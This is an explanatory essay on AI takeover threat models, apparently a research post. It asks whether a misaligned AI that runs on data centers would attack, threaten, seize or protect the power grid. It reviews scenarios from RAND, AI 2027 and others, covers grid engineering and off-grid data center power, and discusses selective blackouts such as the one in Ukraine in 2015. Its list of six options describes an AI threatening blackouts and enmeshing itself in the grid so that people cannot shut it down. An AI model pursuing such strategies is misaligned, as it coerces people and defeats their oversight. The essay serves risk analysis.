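# Would a misaligned AI that depends on data centers attack the power grid or protect it?

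## What do takeover scenarios say about the power grid, and what does an AI need from it?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Researchers who worry that such a system could escape human control, or take power from people altogether, often write scenarios of how this might happen, and these commonly include attacks on infrastructure. The electricity supply is an obvious target because hospitals, water pumps and armies all need it, but AI systems need it too. They run on specialised chips in data centers, which are large buildings full of networked computers. Most data centers buy their power from the public grid, the shared network of power stations, transmission lines and local distribution lines that serves all customers in a region. An attack on the grid that would cripple human resistance could therefore also shut down the AI.

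An AI is compute-dependent if it can act only while it has access to computers with electricity, cooling and a network connection. All software is compute-dependent in this sense, but programs differ in how many machines they can use and who keeps those machines running.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term consequences of AI, argued that an AI that killed everyone now would probably doom itself as well, because present AI systems run on grid electricity and people run the power stations. It was replying to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which everyone on Earth drops dead at the same moment. It is less clear that sabotaging the grid would doom an AI, because a blackout can be limited to one region, can last anywhere from an hour to many months, and leaves alive the people who know how to end it.

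Disruption of critical infrastructure is a common topic in the literature on loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) takes 12 scenarios from that literature, with infrastructure disruption as one category, and plots them by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). It does not estimate how likely any scenario is. The attacker's own need for electricity mainly affects persistence, because an attack on the grid could be very severe but still end early if the AI behind it lost its computers within the day.

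### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The main documented scenario in which rogue AI agents attack power systems comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players across all four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players had to assume that technology and its vulnerabilities would be much the same as today.

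In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computer-controlled machinery in water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, when the government has traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

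Smith and colleagues are vague about what the agents do to the electricity supply. Power systems are among the targets, and they add in a footnote that the AI exerts control over the control systems of water and power supplies. They describe no blackout and do not explain how the agents kept their own computers running. They also record no discussion of this question among the players, although many players wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug.

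This gap is understandable, because RAND designed the exercise to find out what officials would want to know and have ready in a crisis, which required a frightening opponent more than a coherent one. But it limits what the exercise can tell us about a real AI. Players in all four runs judged in the second turn that critical infrastructure was probably heavily compromised, perhaps beyond easy recovery. If that included electricity, the agents were presumably losing machines too, and a government would badly want to know whether they had planned for it. The players did ask for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motivations and psychology, and a good first question would be whether the agents would still need the grid a month later.

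### Scenarios that treat electricity differently

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider autonomous cyberweapons that a state builds and then loses control of. They expect such weapons to target electricity, fuel and water, because states already use threats to those services as a tool of coercion. A physical autonomous weapon, such as a rogue tank, runs out of fuel and ammunition, but they argue that software can copy itself and strike without fuel, munitions or maintenance. On this argument, the conflict between attacking the grid and depending on it hardly arises.

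That last claim is wrong if taken literally, because a model running on a server uses electricity every second, and somebody maintains both the server and the power station behind it. But it is true that the agent brings no supplies of its own and relies on other people's. Dubber and Lazar do not discuss the power supply of those host machines, but their argument about replication partly addresses it. An agent with copies on several continents would lose only some of them in a regional blackout. They concede that delays and limited bandwidth make running one large model across scattered machines slow and awkward, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years. Until someone does, the most capable models need many chips close together, which requires large data centers that use a lot of electricity.

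AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has a takeover in which the AI leaves the grid alone. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose research system Agent-4 turns out to be working against it. In the ending where the company presses on, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own purposes. From the appearance of Agent-4 to the end of that branch, electricity comes up at several points:

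- In late 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but it holds back because humans could still likely "pull the plug". It works through office politics and lobbying instead. Part of its case for more autonomy is that it could optimise power plants and data centers.
- In 2028 it directs the construction of special economic zones full of robots and factories. The writers expect this robot economy to need its own energy and raw materials once it rivals the human one in size, so the factories turn out mining equipment and solar panels in advance.
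- In 2030 its successor covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and only then kills nearly everyone, with biological weapons.

In this scenario, the AI attacks only after it has robots and energy. By 2030 it is roughly what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as systems that, joined to factories, mines and robots, could maintain and expand themselves without human labor, including the upkeep of the power plants that run them.

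The story's writers say that they explored many other branches and are not particularly attached to this one. The AI's situation in it is also very easy, because the government is eager to industrialise, warnings have no effect, and the AI can wait for years. Such an AI would gain nothing from a blackout. The story is less informative about an AI that people catch early and that expects to lose its computers within days whatever it does. The agents in RAND's exercise might be in that position, but we can't tell because their motives aren't stated.

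None of these works is an evidence-based forecast on this point, but they show that scenario writers disagree about the basic relation between an AI and the grid. Part of that disagreement depends on how grids work.

### How a power grid works

Power stations turn fuel, falling water, wind or sunlight into electricity. Transformers at the station raise the voltage, and transmission lines carry the power over long distances. Near the customers, substations lower the voltage and feed distribution lines, the smaller wires that run along streets. Transmitting at high voltage reduces the power lost as heat. The power a line delivers is voltage times current, while the power it loses is proportional to the square of the current, so at ten times the voltage a line can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. The grid therefore depends on large transformers,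 which manufacturers build to order, and a replacement can take a year or more to arrive.

The wires themselves store almost no energy. Generation therefore has to match consumption (plus losses) from one moment to the next, and the sign of a mismatch is the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Most of the generators in a traditional grid are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with this frequency. When customers draw more power than the stations put in, the difference comes out of the energy of rotation. The machines slow down, and the frequency falls at a rate of

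$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0 \, \Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is generation minus demand, $S$ is the combined rating of the rotating machines, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply full output. Suppose that $H$ is 4 seconds and that generation suddenly falls 5% short. The frequency of a 60-hertz system then starts to drop by almost 0.4 hertz per second. That sounds small, but generators tolerate only a narrow band, and in much of North America automatic relays begin to disconnect customers at around 59.5 or 59.3 hertz. Without help from reserve generators or batteries, the system in this example would get there in about two seconds. A large data center that suddenly stops drawing power causes the opposite problem, and the frequency rises.

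An interconnection is a large area whose alternating-current grid runs at one common frequency. The contiguous United States has three, the Eastern, Western and Texas systems, with only limited links between them. A disturbance anywhere in an interconnection affects every generator in it. This helps when a single station fails, because thousands of other generators share its load, but it also means that problems can spread.

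When electricity runs short, operators can shed load, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep supply and demand in balance for the rest. If they shed too little or too late, failures can cascade. One overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts immediately to neighboring lines, and these overload and disconnect in turn. Generators also disconnect to avoid damage when voltage or frequency is abnormal, which deepens the shortage. In August 2003, a cascade that began with a few line failures in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

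Most of the equipment usually survives such an event because it disconnects itself, so a blackout doesn't mean the grid is broken, though takeover stories tend to confuse the two. Restarting the grid still takes hours at best and sometimes days. A typical power station needs electricity for its own pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. Operators therefore have to begin with a black start, which means restarting the grid from generators that need no outside power, such as certain hydroelectric plants, or gas turbines with their own starter engines. These supply a line to the next station, which starts up and takes on a few customers, and operators repeat the process with other stations. Connecting too many customers at once would lower the frequency and shut the grid down again.

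### From the transmission line to the chip

A large AI data center often takes its power straight from the transmission network, through a substation at the edge of the site. Transformers there lower the voltage, and switchgear (banks of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings. Close to the computers, more equipment converts the alternating current to direct current and lowers the voltage in stages to the roughly one volt that a modern chip uses. At that voltage, a 1,000-watt chip draws about 1,000 amperes.

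A data center's backup batteries and generators are meant to carry it through a grid failure of limited length. The batteries take over within milliseconds but last only minutes, so they only supply power until the generators, usually diesel engines, have started. The generators run for as long as they have fuel. After that, trucks have to bring more, and the same blackout may have affected the roads and fuel depots they rely on. Some operators give full backup to the machines that serve customers and less to those that train new models, since a training run can resume from a saved copy.

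Some data centers also have on-site generation, also called behind-the-meter generation, which means power plants built at the site to supply it directly. Running a site on its own generation while disconnected from the public grid is called islanding, and a local network of generators and loads that can do this is called a microgrid. A site designed this way could in principle keep running through a long blackout if its fuel supply continued.

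An AI with power for its chips still needs cooling and, to act outside the data center, a working network. Nearly all the power a chip consumes ends up as heat, and the densest AI hardware relies on pumped liquid to carry that heat away. If the pumps stop, the chips have to slow down or shut off very quickly, so the pumps and chillers need backup power too. In many places the site also needs water from a public utility that itself runs on electricity. To operate machinery, send messages or coordinate copies in different cities, an AI depends on fiber-optic lines, with powered equipment along the route and at every exchange. Telephone and internet companies keep batteries and generators at many of these points, but they can keep this equipment running only for a limited time. A data center could therefore keep running through a regional blackout but lose contact with most people and systems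 outside it.

### Six ways to treat the grid

A misaligned AI that could interfere with the power system would have at least six options, and some would harm the AI itself much more than others.

1. It could destroy equipment. The outage would then last until people had replaced what was broken. This does people the most lasting harm, and it is also the hardest choice to reverse if the AI turns out to need the power.
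2. It could cause a temporary blackout, in which customers lose power but the equipment survives. The AI's own sites would have to last only until operators had restarted the grid.
3. It could threaten a blackout. This uses up no electricity unless the AI carries out the threat. It does require a demand and someone to hear it, so the silent agents of RAND's exercise are not doing this.
4. It could take control of operations, and so decide which stations run and which customers receive power. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, expects savvy AI agents to enmesh themselves in essential functions such as power grids, because this would make people less able to deactivate them. The grid keeps working in this case, and that is the point of it.
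5. It could leave the grid alone and draw power like any other customer, which is roughly what happens in AI 2027 until the robots are ready.
6. It could defend the grid, whether from storms, from human saboteurs or from other AI systems. Neither the RAND exercise nor the takeover in AI 2027 includes this, although it follows naturally enough from compute-dependence.

An AI could try to make either a destructive attack or a temporary blackout selective, cutting power to some users while others, including its own data centers, keep it. If selective attacks were easy, the AI would mostly not have to choose between attacking the grid and protecting its own power supply. The options also overlap, because grid operators already choose who loses power when they shed load. An AI that had quietly taken control of operations could therefore threaten to cut off particular customers while keeping its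 own chips running.

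## Can an AI get enough electricity without the public grid?

Whether an AI can get enough electricity without the public grid depends mostly on how much computing it has to keep running. A server that can run a capable model uses roughly as much electricity as eight American homes, while the largest AI campuses use as much as a big city. A small generator could power the server for weeks. A campus that lost the grid would need its own power station and a steady supply of gas, and few campuses have one large enough.

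### How much does it have to keep?

A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts (kW) at full load. Newer chips draw more. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by the research group Epoch AI of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the United States, describes a campus at Abilene, Texas, with 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in each of eight buildings and a planned 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power. That is 3 kW per chip including cooling, or 24 kW for eight chips.

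Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model of about 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at one byte each, with some room left for working memory. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, and some of these probably need several servers, but even then a single copy would run on tens of kilowatts. Since a server handles many requests at once, one copy could hold many conversations or work on dozens of tasks in parallel. It couldn't do much AI research, because testing new ideas takes a lot of chips, and it couldn't train a successor that could compete with the best models.

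Ten megawatts (MW) would run about 3,300 Blackwell chips, enough for roughly 400 copies of the AI if each copy occupies eight chips. With this much electricity, the AI could plausibly do the work of a large organisation. It could also train an existing model further, but it would have far less electricity than companies use to build a new one.

An AI would need a data center campus to run many copies of itself or train the next model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November 2026, estimating that its computers can draw about 1,037 MW. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis follows at 946 MW, then Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which add roughly 20 to 40% at peak, and about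 one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Still, 1 GW would be enough to run about 40,000 copies on eight chips each, or to train the next model.

An AI that fell from a campus to a single server would therefore lose more than 99.99% of its computing power. Whether it could tolerate that loss depends on its competition. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's leading AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for a year, a site that matched the leader at the start and did not expand would end the year with less than a third of the leader's capacity. An AI that had blacked out its own campus would fall behind much faster, and its rivals might include AI systems that people were using to hunt for it. Some rivals would keep running even if the whole eastern grid went down, because New Carlisle and Memphis are in the Eastern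 Interconnection but Abilene is in the Texas one, and other very large sites are abroad. An AI with no serious rivals could operate with less computing power for a while at much less risk.

The AI could also stop running for a while, since a blackout doesn't delete it. The model's weights, the parameter values that training produced, are stored on drives that keep their contents for months without power, and usually much longer. But the AI can't do anything while it's off, and to run again it needs someone to restore power to the machines, check the cooling, repair whatever failed and start the software.

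Operators can set servers to start automatically when electricity returns. After a blackout of a few hours, an AI that had been running as part of an ordinary service might therefore restart without anyone's help. After a blackout of several weeks, people would be choosing what to restart first, and if they suspected that an AI had caused the blackout, they would presumably inspect closely what had been running. The AI couldn't argue, hide or move its files while the power was out, so it would come back only if somebody wanted it back or failed to notice it.

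### Batteries and diesel

The batteries beside a server room last minutes. Companies have begun to install far larger ones next to AI sites. These typically last two to four hours, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by Thomas, the head of the market research firm Cleanview, describes Meta's planned data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, where 176 Tesla battery containers will hold 678 megawatt-hours and deliver up to 339 megawatts. At full output, they would last two hours.

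Diesel generators can run for as long as trucks keep delivering fuel. A campus that draws 1 GW uses 24 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kWh of heat, and a large generator turns 35 to 40% of that into electricity, so each kWh takes 0.06 to 0.07 gallons. At the higher figure, the campus burns about 1.7 million gallons a day, or around 1% of US diesel use. An American road tanker carries about 8,000 gallons, so the campus would need about 210 tanker loads a day.

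| What the AI keeps | Power | Diesel per day | Tanker deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip server | 10 kW | about 20 gallons (small engines are less efficient) | about one a year |
| Some hundreds of copies | 10 MW | 17,000 gallons | two a day |
| A frontier campus | 1 GW | 1.7 million gallons | 210 a day |

To run on diesel, the 1 GW campus would need a fuel truck to arrive and unload every seven minutes, day and night. Data centers with diesel backup commonly store enough for a day or two. Two days' supply for the campus is 3.4 million gallons, enough to fill about five Olympic swimming pools. The server could run for six or seven weeks on a 1,000-gallon tank, a size found on many farms.

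Several of the largest AI sites don't have diesel on this scale. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI in Memphis and Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, left out diesel backup, which made the buildings cheaper. For its Fairwater site in Atlanta, Microsoft chose a location with a very reliable grid connection and left out both on-site generation and battery-backed power supplies for its AI chips. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) describe a clear trend towards less redundancy across the designs they track, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

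This makes commercial sense, since a company that loses only a few hours a year would rather save the money. But a regional blackout would stop some of the world's largest concentrations of AI chips almost immediately, while an ordinary bank's data center would keep running.

### Why a power plant next door may not be enough

The other way to do without the grid is to generate power on site. Most of the new plants burn natural gas, either in turbines (many of them adapted jet engines) or in large piston engines. Others use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction without burning it.

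Companies are building these plants mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can now take up to seven years for a large data center in northern Virginia. A site that opens years earlier earns billions of dollars more. Surviving a blackout is a secondary concern at best, and the plants are designed accordingly.

Some gas plants are too small to run their data centers without the grid. Abilene has a gas plant of about 350 MW, which Oracle has described as backup because the campus draws mainly on the grid, as WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports. That plant could supply about a third of the power the campus needs, including cooling. Crusoe has ordered many more turbines and may put some of them there, which would raise that share.

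A power plant can be large enough to supply a data center and still be tied to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues distinguish sites that can open a breaker and run alone from sites that only export. At an export-only site, the plant supplies the data center and sells the surplus, so the data center never buys from the grid. But the plant and the data center are still connected to the same alternating-current system as everyone else, and a disturbance in that system reaches the data center through the plant.

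Whether a data center can rely on a power plant next door depends on contracts as much as physical connections. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 760 MW data center and a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. According to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, the two arrangements of this type that the state had approved by then carry the same requirement. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the data center must cut its consumption or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. In a severe shortage, the plant would therefore supply other customers instead of the data center.

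Even if the plant is big enough, is wired so that it can separate from the public grid, and has no prior claims on its output, the site still has to keep its own frequency stable. It has only a few dozen or a few hundred generators to absorb every mismatch between supply and demand, while a public grid has thousands. AI training makes this harder because tens of thousands of chips work in step and can all pause at once to exchange results, which causes a sudden drop in demand.

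If a pause in computing cuts demand by 200 MW on an interconnection with 500,000 MW of rotating machines, each storing enough energy for four seconds of full output, the frequency begins to rise by about 0.003 hertz per second, which nobody would notice. On an isolated grid with 1,500 MW of engines that store two seconds' worth, it rises by 2 hertz per second. Unless batteries or very fast controls respond, the engines will reach their safety limits and disconnect in about a second.

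xAI ran into a version of this at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site. Holbrook and colleagues describe swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which twisted the turbine shafts and wore them out early. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load. Other sites use heavy flywheels, which can supply or absorb power for 5 to 30 seconds, or synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that have no engine attached and help to steady the voltage.

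If an island runs only on batteries, solar panels or fuel cells, its circuit breakers may fail to cut off a short circuit. A breaker detects a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can push five to ten times their normal current into a fault, but the electronics that connect these other sources limit the surge to between 1.2 and 2 times normal current, which the breakers can't distinguish from high demand. Engineers can solve this with extra equipment, but the AI would need someone to buy and install it before the blackout.

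An island that shuts down completely needs a black start, which means restarting without outside power. Piston engines are good at this. The Caterpillar models that Thomas describes start in under ten seconds and need no outside equipment. A site with hundreds of them could restart in small steps, which would be easier than restarting a few large turbines.

### How much of this exists?

An AI could get much less electricity without the public grid than announced projects suggest. In March 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of on-site gas generation operating at data centers worldwide and about 114 GW planned across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that about 7.5 GW of the planned capacity was under construction.

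Cleanview's count covers only the United States but includes fuel cells and other sources. By mid-2026, Thomas had found 59 sites with about 90 GW of planned generation. Of this, 1.99 GW was already operating at four projects, 1.09 GW was under construction, 32.48 GW had permits, and 53.29 GW was only announced or in early planning. His construction figure is much lower than BloombergNEF's, perhaps because he counts the power equipment itself. Projects with about 7.8 GW had begun work on some part of the site, but many had started with the data center, and satellite images showed no generators there.

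About 2% of the planned capacity is running today. Thomas expects around 3 GW by the end of 2026, and between 5 and 13 GW a year later, depending on permits. Holbrook and colleagues also give a figure of about 3 GW, but they describe it in one place as a forecast for the end of the year and in another as capacity already running. They are more optimistic about later growth because they count firm equipment orders, which they put at 75 GW.

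Even the 2 GW figure overstates how much AI computing could run without the grid. It consists of 1,498 MW at Colossus 1 and 2, 360 MW at Abilene and 132 MW at a Vantage site in Sterling, Virginia. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* notes that Colossus 1 began off-grid but has since connected. Abilene's plant is too small to power the whole campus. Colossus 2 comes closest to a frontier campus with its own power station. It is hard to judge from the turbine count whether it could run near full load through a long regional blackout, since that depends on spare units, controls and, above all, gas.

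The most ambitious attempt to run a data center permanently off the grid is Stargate Frontier, which Vantage is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, near Abilene. It will have ten buildings with 1.4 GW of computers, and Epoch AI lists on-site gas as its only source of power. RCR Wireless' *Vantage Data Centers plans $25B AI campus in Texas* (2025) reported that Vantage expected the first building to operate in the second half of 2026. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that operations would start "imminently". Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, from November, describes construction as well underway. VoltaGrid, which is building the power station, had just received a permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW. Its earlier permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Epoch AI expects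 completion at the end of 2028.

An earlier version of the plan for that plant had 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computers, which gives some idea of how much generating capacity a data center needs to run without the grid. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cooling on the hottest days, and another 10 to 17% to spare engines that cover for breakdowns and maintenance. An off-grid data center has to own all of its spares instead of sharing them with millions of other grid customers.

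Many of these sites will be off-grid only temporarily. Companies often plan to run on their own plant until the utility can connect them, then keep the plant as backup. Meta's data center in El Paso, for example, will run off-grid for its first five years on 813 small gas generators. For an AI that wanted to survive a blackout, a grid-connected site with a full-sized plant would be better than an off-grid one, because it could lose either source of power and keep running. If even a quarter of the planned capacity is built this way, the answer to this section's question will be quite different in 2030. An off-grid campus would also be harder for people to shut down from outside.

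### How reliable are the islands?

Opinions differ, and most of the people who offer them have a commercial interest in the answer. Cully Cavness, the president of Crusoe, says in Axios' *AI boom drives clash over grid power vs. going it alone* that engineers can design data centers to run off-grid for years. Amanda Peterson Corio, who heads data center energy at Google, says in effect that an off-grid site has to be overbuilt to be as reliable as the grid, which is compatible with Cavness's claim. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that off-grid power is "a flimsy way to deploy AI".

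The record of powering data centers without the public grid is short and mixed so far. An off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in the summer of 2026 and had to run on diesel generators. At Abilene, winter weather took several buildings offline for days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, the cold disrupted the liquid cooling, so the chips were idle even where they had electricity.

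Delays are more common than breakdowns. In New Mexico, a campus called Project Jupiter is supposed to run on 2.45 GW of fuel cells, but its gas pipeline missed a contractual deadline of August 2026 with no pipe laid. The state's top land official has rejected the route, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 if all goes well. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (June 2026) concludes that OpenAI's reliance on its own power plants has so far been slower and more expensive than its competitors' approach.

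The industry measures reliability as the share of the year that power is available. The US grid averages 99.93%, or about six hours without power a year. Some developers plan for 99% while they are off-grid, or about 88 hours. That would be a serious problem for a commercial service, but an AI trying to get through a blackout of several weeks could easily tolerate it, provided that someone restarts the machines each time. Long outages are a bigger problem. The Virginia site got through its 24 hours because it had diesel and could presumably have ordered more, but in a regional blackout it might not have been able to get more.

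### What an island still needs from outside

A campus that generates its own electricity from gas needs a pipeline, so it depends on the gas network instead of the public grid. Holbrook and colleagues mention a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which is enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, 1 GW needs around 200 million cubic feet a day, and nobody stores much of that on site. Trucks can carry liquefied gas, but each holds a little under a million cubic feet, so the campus would again need more than 200 deliveries a day.

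Gas pipelines also need electricity. Wells use electric pumps and controls to extract the gas, which goes through processing plants before compressors push it along the pipeline. Many compressors burn gas from their own pipeline, but others have electric motors, and all of them depend on control systems and communications.

In February 2021, gas and electricity supplies failed together in Texas. A winter storm froze gas wells and power stations while people were turning up their heating. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 MW of load, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The utilities also cut off some gas facilities, because their owners had never registered them as critical. The state's gas production fell by almost half, and with less gas, more power stations failed, which made the electricity shortage worse.

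The storm is an imperfect test of how the gas supply would hold up in a blackout, because freezing reduced the supply more than the loss of electricity did. Wells would not freeze in a blackout during mild weather, and Texas has since required gas companies to identify their critical facilities. On the other hand, ERCOT kept most of its grid running throughout the storm. No American gas network has had to operate for weeks with an entire interconnection without power, so any estimate of how long the gas would flow is a guess. The gas already in the pipes would probably last hours, perhaps longer if other customers had stopped using it.

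Holbrook and colleagues list several ways a site can prepare for this: separate pipeline feeds, stored liquefied gas, engines that can burn a second fuel, and spare compressors to raise the pressure at the plant. They also stress the difference between a firm contract, which reserves capacity in the pipe, and an interruptible one, which the pipeline company can cut when gas is scarce. But a firm contract doesn't help much if the compressor station upstream has no power.

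Solar power avoids the fuel problem and already works at a small scale. Since June 2025, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, but the site has the grid as backup. Desert panels average about a quarter of their rated output, so 12 MW of panels yield around 3 MW, which is in the range that an AI running many copies of itself would need. A 1 GW campus would need about 4,000 MW of panels, covering some 30 square miles, and enough batteries to last through the night and through cloudy weeks. Nobody has built an off-grid solar site close to that size.

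Spare parts would become a problem more slowly. Gas engines typically need minor servicing every 2,000 hours of running, or about every three months. The 620 engines at Shackelford County therefore need nearly 50 services a week, all currently done by people. The spare engines would make up for some missed servicing at first. Caterpillar's schedule calls for overhauling the upper part of the engine after 20,000 hours, about two and a half years, and the whole engine after 80,000.

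Turbines need maintenance less often, but their parts are harder to replace. The blades have to withstand extreme heat, and Pandey and colleagues write that four companies make nearly all of the West's supply, using special nickel alloys that contain several scarce metals. These companies' factories run on the public grid. An AI that permanently wrecked the grid might therefore keep an island running for months or even a few years, but it would be using up parts that no one was making any more.

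Water is less of a constraint than it first appears. Older data centers evaporate large amounts of it to carry heat away, but at least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed loops, which recirculate the same liquid. Closed loops use more electricity, so they require more generators and more gas. Piston engines with radiators also need very little water, although some turbines need a continuous supply to keep their emissions down. An AI that no longer cared about air quality rules could probably find ways to do without some of that water.

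Telecommunications are harder for a site to provide for itself. In a blackout, the backup power along its fiber-optic lines would run out after hours or days. A satellite link would still work if its ground station were outside the blackout, but it would carry a tiny fraction of the data that a large fiber cable does. An AI running on one server could use that link to send instructions and keep working with people far away, but the link would have far too little capacity for a campus that sells computing to millions of customers, or for training one model across several sites. The site's power plant may also need a connection, because the companies that run these plants monitor the engines remotely and send technicians when something looks wrong.

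## Could an attacker black out some users and spare others?

An AI whose data centers cannot run for long without the grid could survive a blackout it caused if the attack spared those data centers. Small selective blackouts are clearly possible, because utilities arrange them in serious shortages and hackers caused one in Ukraine in 2015. Large ones are much harder, because a blackout big enough to cripple a whole country's resistance would probably also cut grid power to many of the AI's own machines.

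### The case for selectivity

When grid operators shed load, they choose who loses power. They usually open switches at substations, each of which feeds a distribution line with hundreds or thousands of customers. Utilities try to leave on the lines that serve hospitals and other essential users, and they rotate outages among the rest. *Colombia Blames Attack for Southern Blackout* (Rio Times, 2026) describes a case in which explosives damaged a transmission line in southern Colombia on 15 November. Three days later, the neighboring department of Caquetá was still getting electricity in three-hour blocks, but hospitals, water plants and prisons had a continuous supply.

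These cuts can also be short. On 26 November a short circuit at one Israeli generating unit forced operators to reduce load, and parts of Tel Aviv and several other cities lost power. According to UA.NEWS's *A blackout occurred in Israel due to a short circuit* (2026), the operators brought in reserve plants and then restored power to everyone.

Load shedding is imprecise because a switch cuts off everyone on its line and the utility's list of essential customers may be wrong. In February 2021, some Texas utilities made the power shortage worse by cutting off gas facilities, even though they had full control of their own switches. An attacker working from stolen records would presumably make more such mistakes.

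Many large data centers connect straight to the transmission network, while homes draw power from distribution lines, which mostly run below 35 kilovolts. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) reports that NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has drafted rules for large computing sites connected at 60 kilovolts or above. An attacker could therefore switch off a city's neighborhoods one by one without touching the line to a data center outside it.

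This advantage may shrink as the rules change. US regulators have told six grid operators to consider new terms for large customers, including service for those willing to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. A data center that accepted such terms to get connected sooner would be among the first to lose grid power in an emergency.

An attacker could also choose which interconnection to black out, but this is a cruder kind of selection because there are only three and each covers a very large area. When a large block of demand disappeared in Virginia in July 2026, an amateur's home monitor in Ohio picked up the same jump in frequency. kilovar1959 explains in *Three Points on One Interconnection* that this happened because the whole Eastern Interconnection shares a single frequency. Texas and the West run at their own frequencies, and the links between the systems convert alternating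 current to direct current and back, so they can carry power without carrying the disturbance. An AI with enough machines in one interconnection could therefore, in principle, survive the collapse of another.

In the best-documented selective attack, on 23 December 2015, hackers broke into three regional distribution companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to a US government report quoted in My Central Oregon's *Hackers caused mass blackout in Ukraine, US officials say* (2016). The investigators thought the hackers had coordinated the three intrusions and had probably studied the companies' networks at length beforehand. The companies restored power within a few hours, according to eWeek's *Hackers infiltrated Ukrainian power grid months before cyber-attack* (2016). In 2021, the American cybersecurity agency CISA updated its alert *Cyber-Attack Against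 Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) to state that the US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

The rest of Ukraine kept its electricity. Each company served its own region, so the blackout stopped roughly where the companies' lines did. The customers who lost power had probably been using a few hundred megawatts at most, around 1% of what the national grid was carrying, and the generators could adjust to that without much trouble.

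A newer case may show finer control. Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 as American forces arrived to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. La Tercera's *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela* relays a New York Times report in which unnamed US officials say that a military cyberattack caused the blackout and that the Pentagon had made sure power could return quickly. Most residents were without electricity for only minutes, but neighborhoods near the base where the forces found Maduro were without it for up to 36 hours. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated*, which draws on the same report, gives a figure of up to three days for those neighborhoods.

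If the officials' account is accurate, this is the best evidence so far that an attacker can choose both the place and the length of a blackout. But RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* points out that nobody outside the operation knows what the US cyber forces contributed, and Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) describes Venezuela's grid as exceptionally fragile. It's also unclear whether the attackers planned the long outage near the base. If it was an accident, the area they cared about most lost power for at least a day longer than they intended.

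### Lost demand threatens the customers who remain

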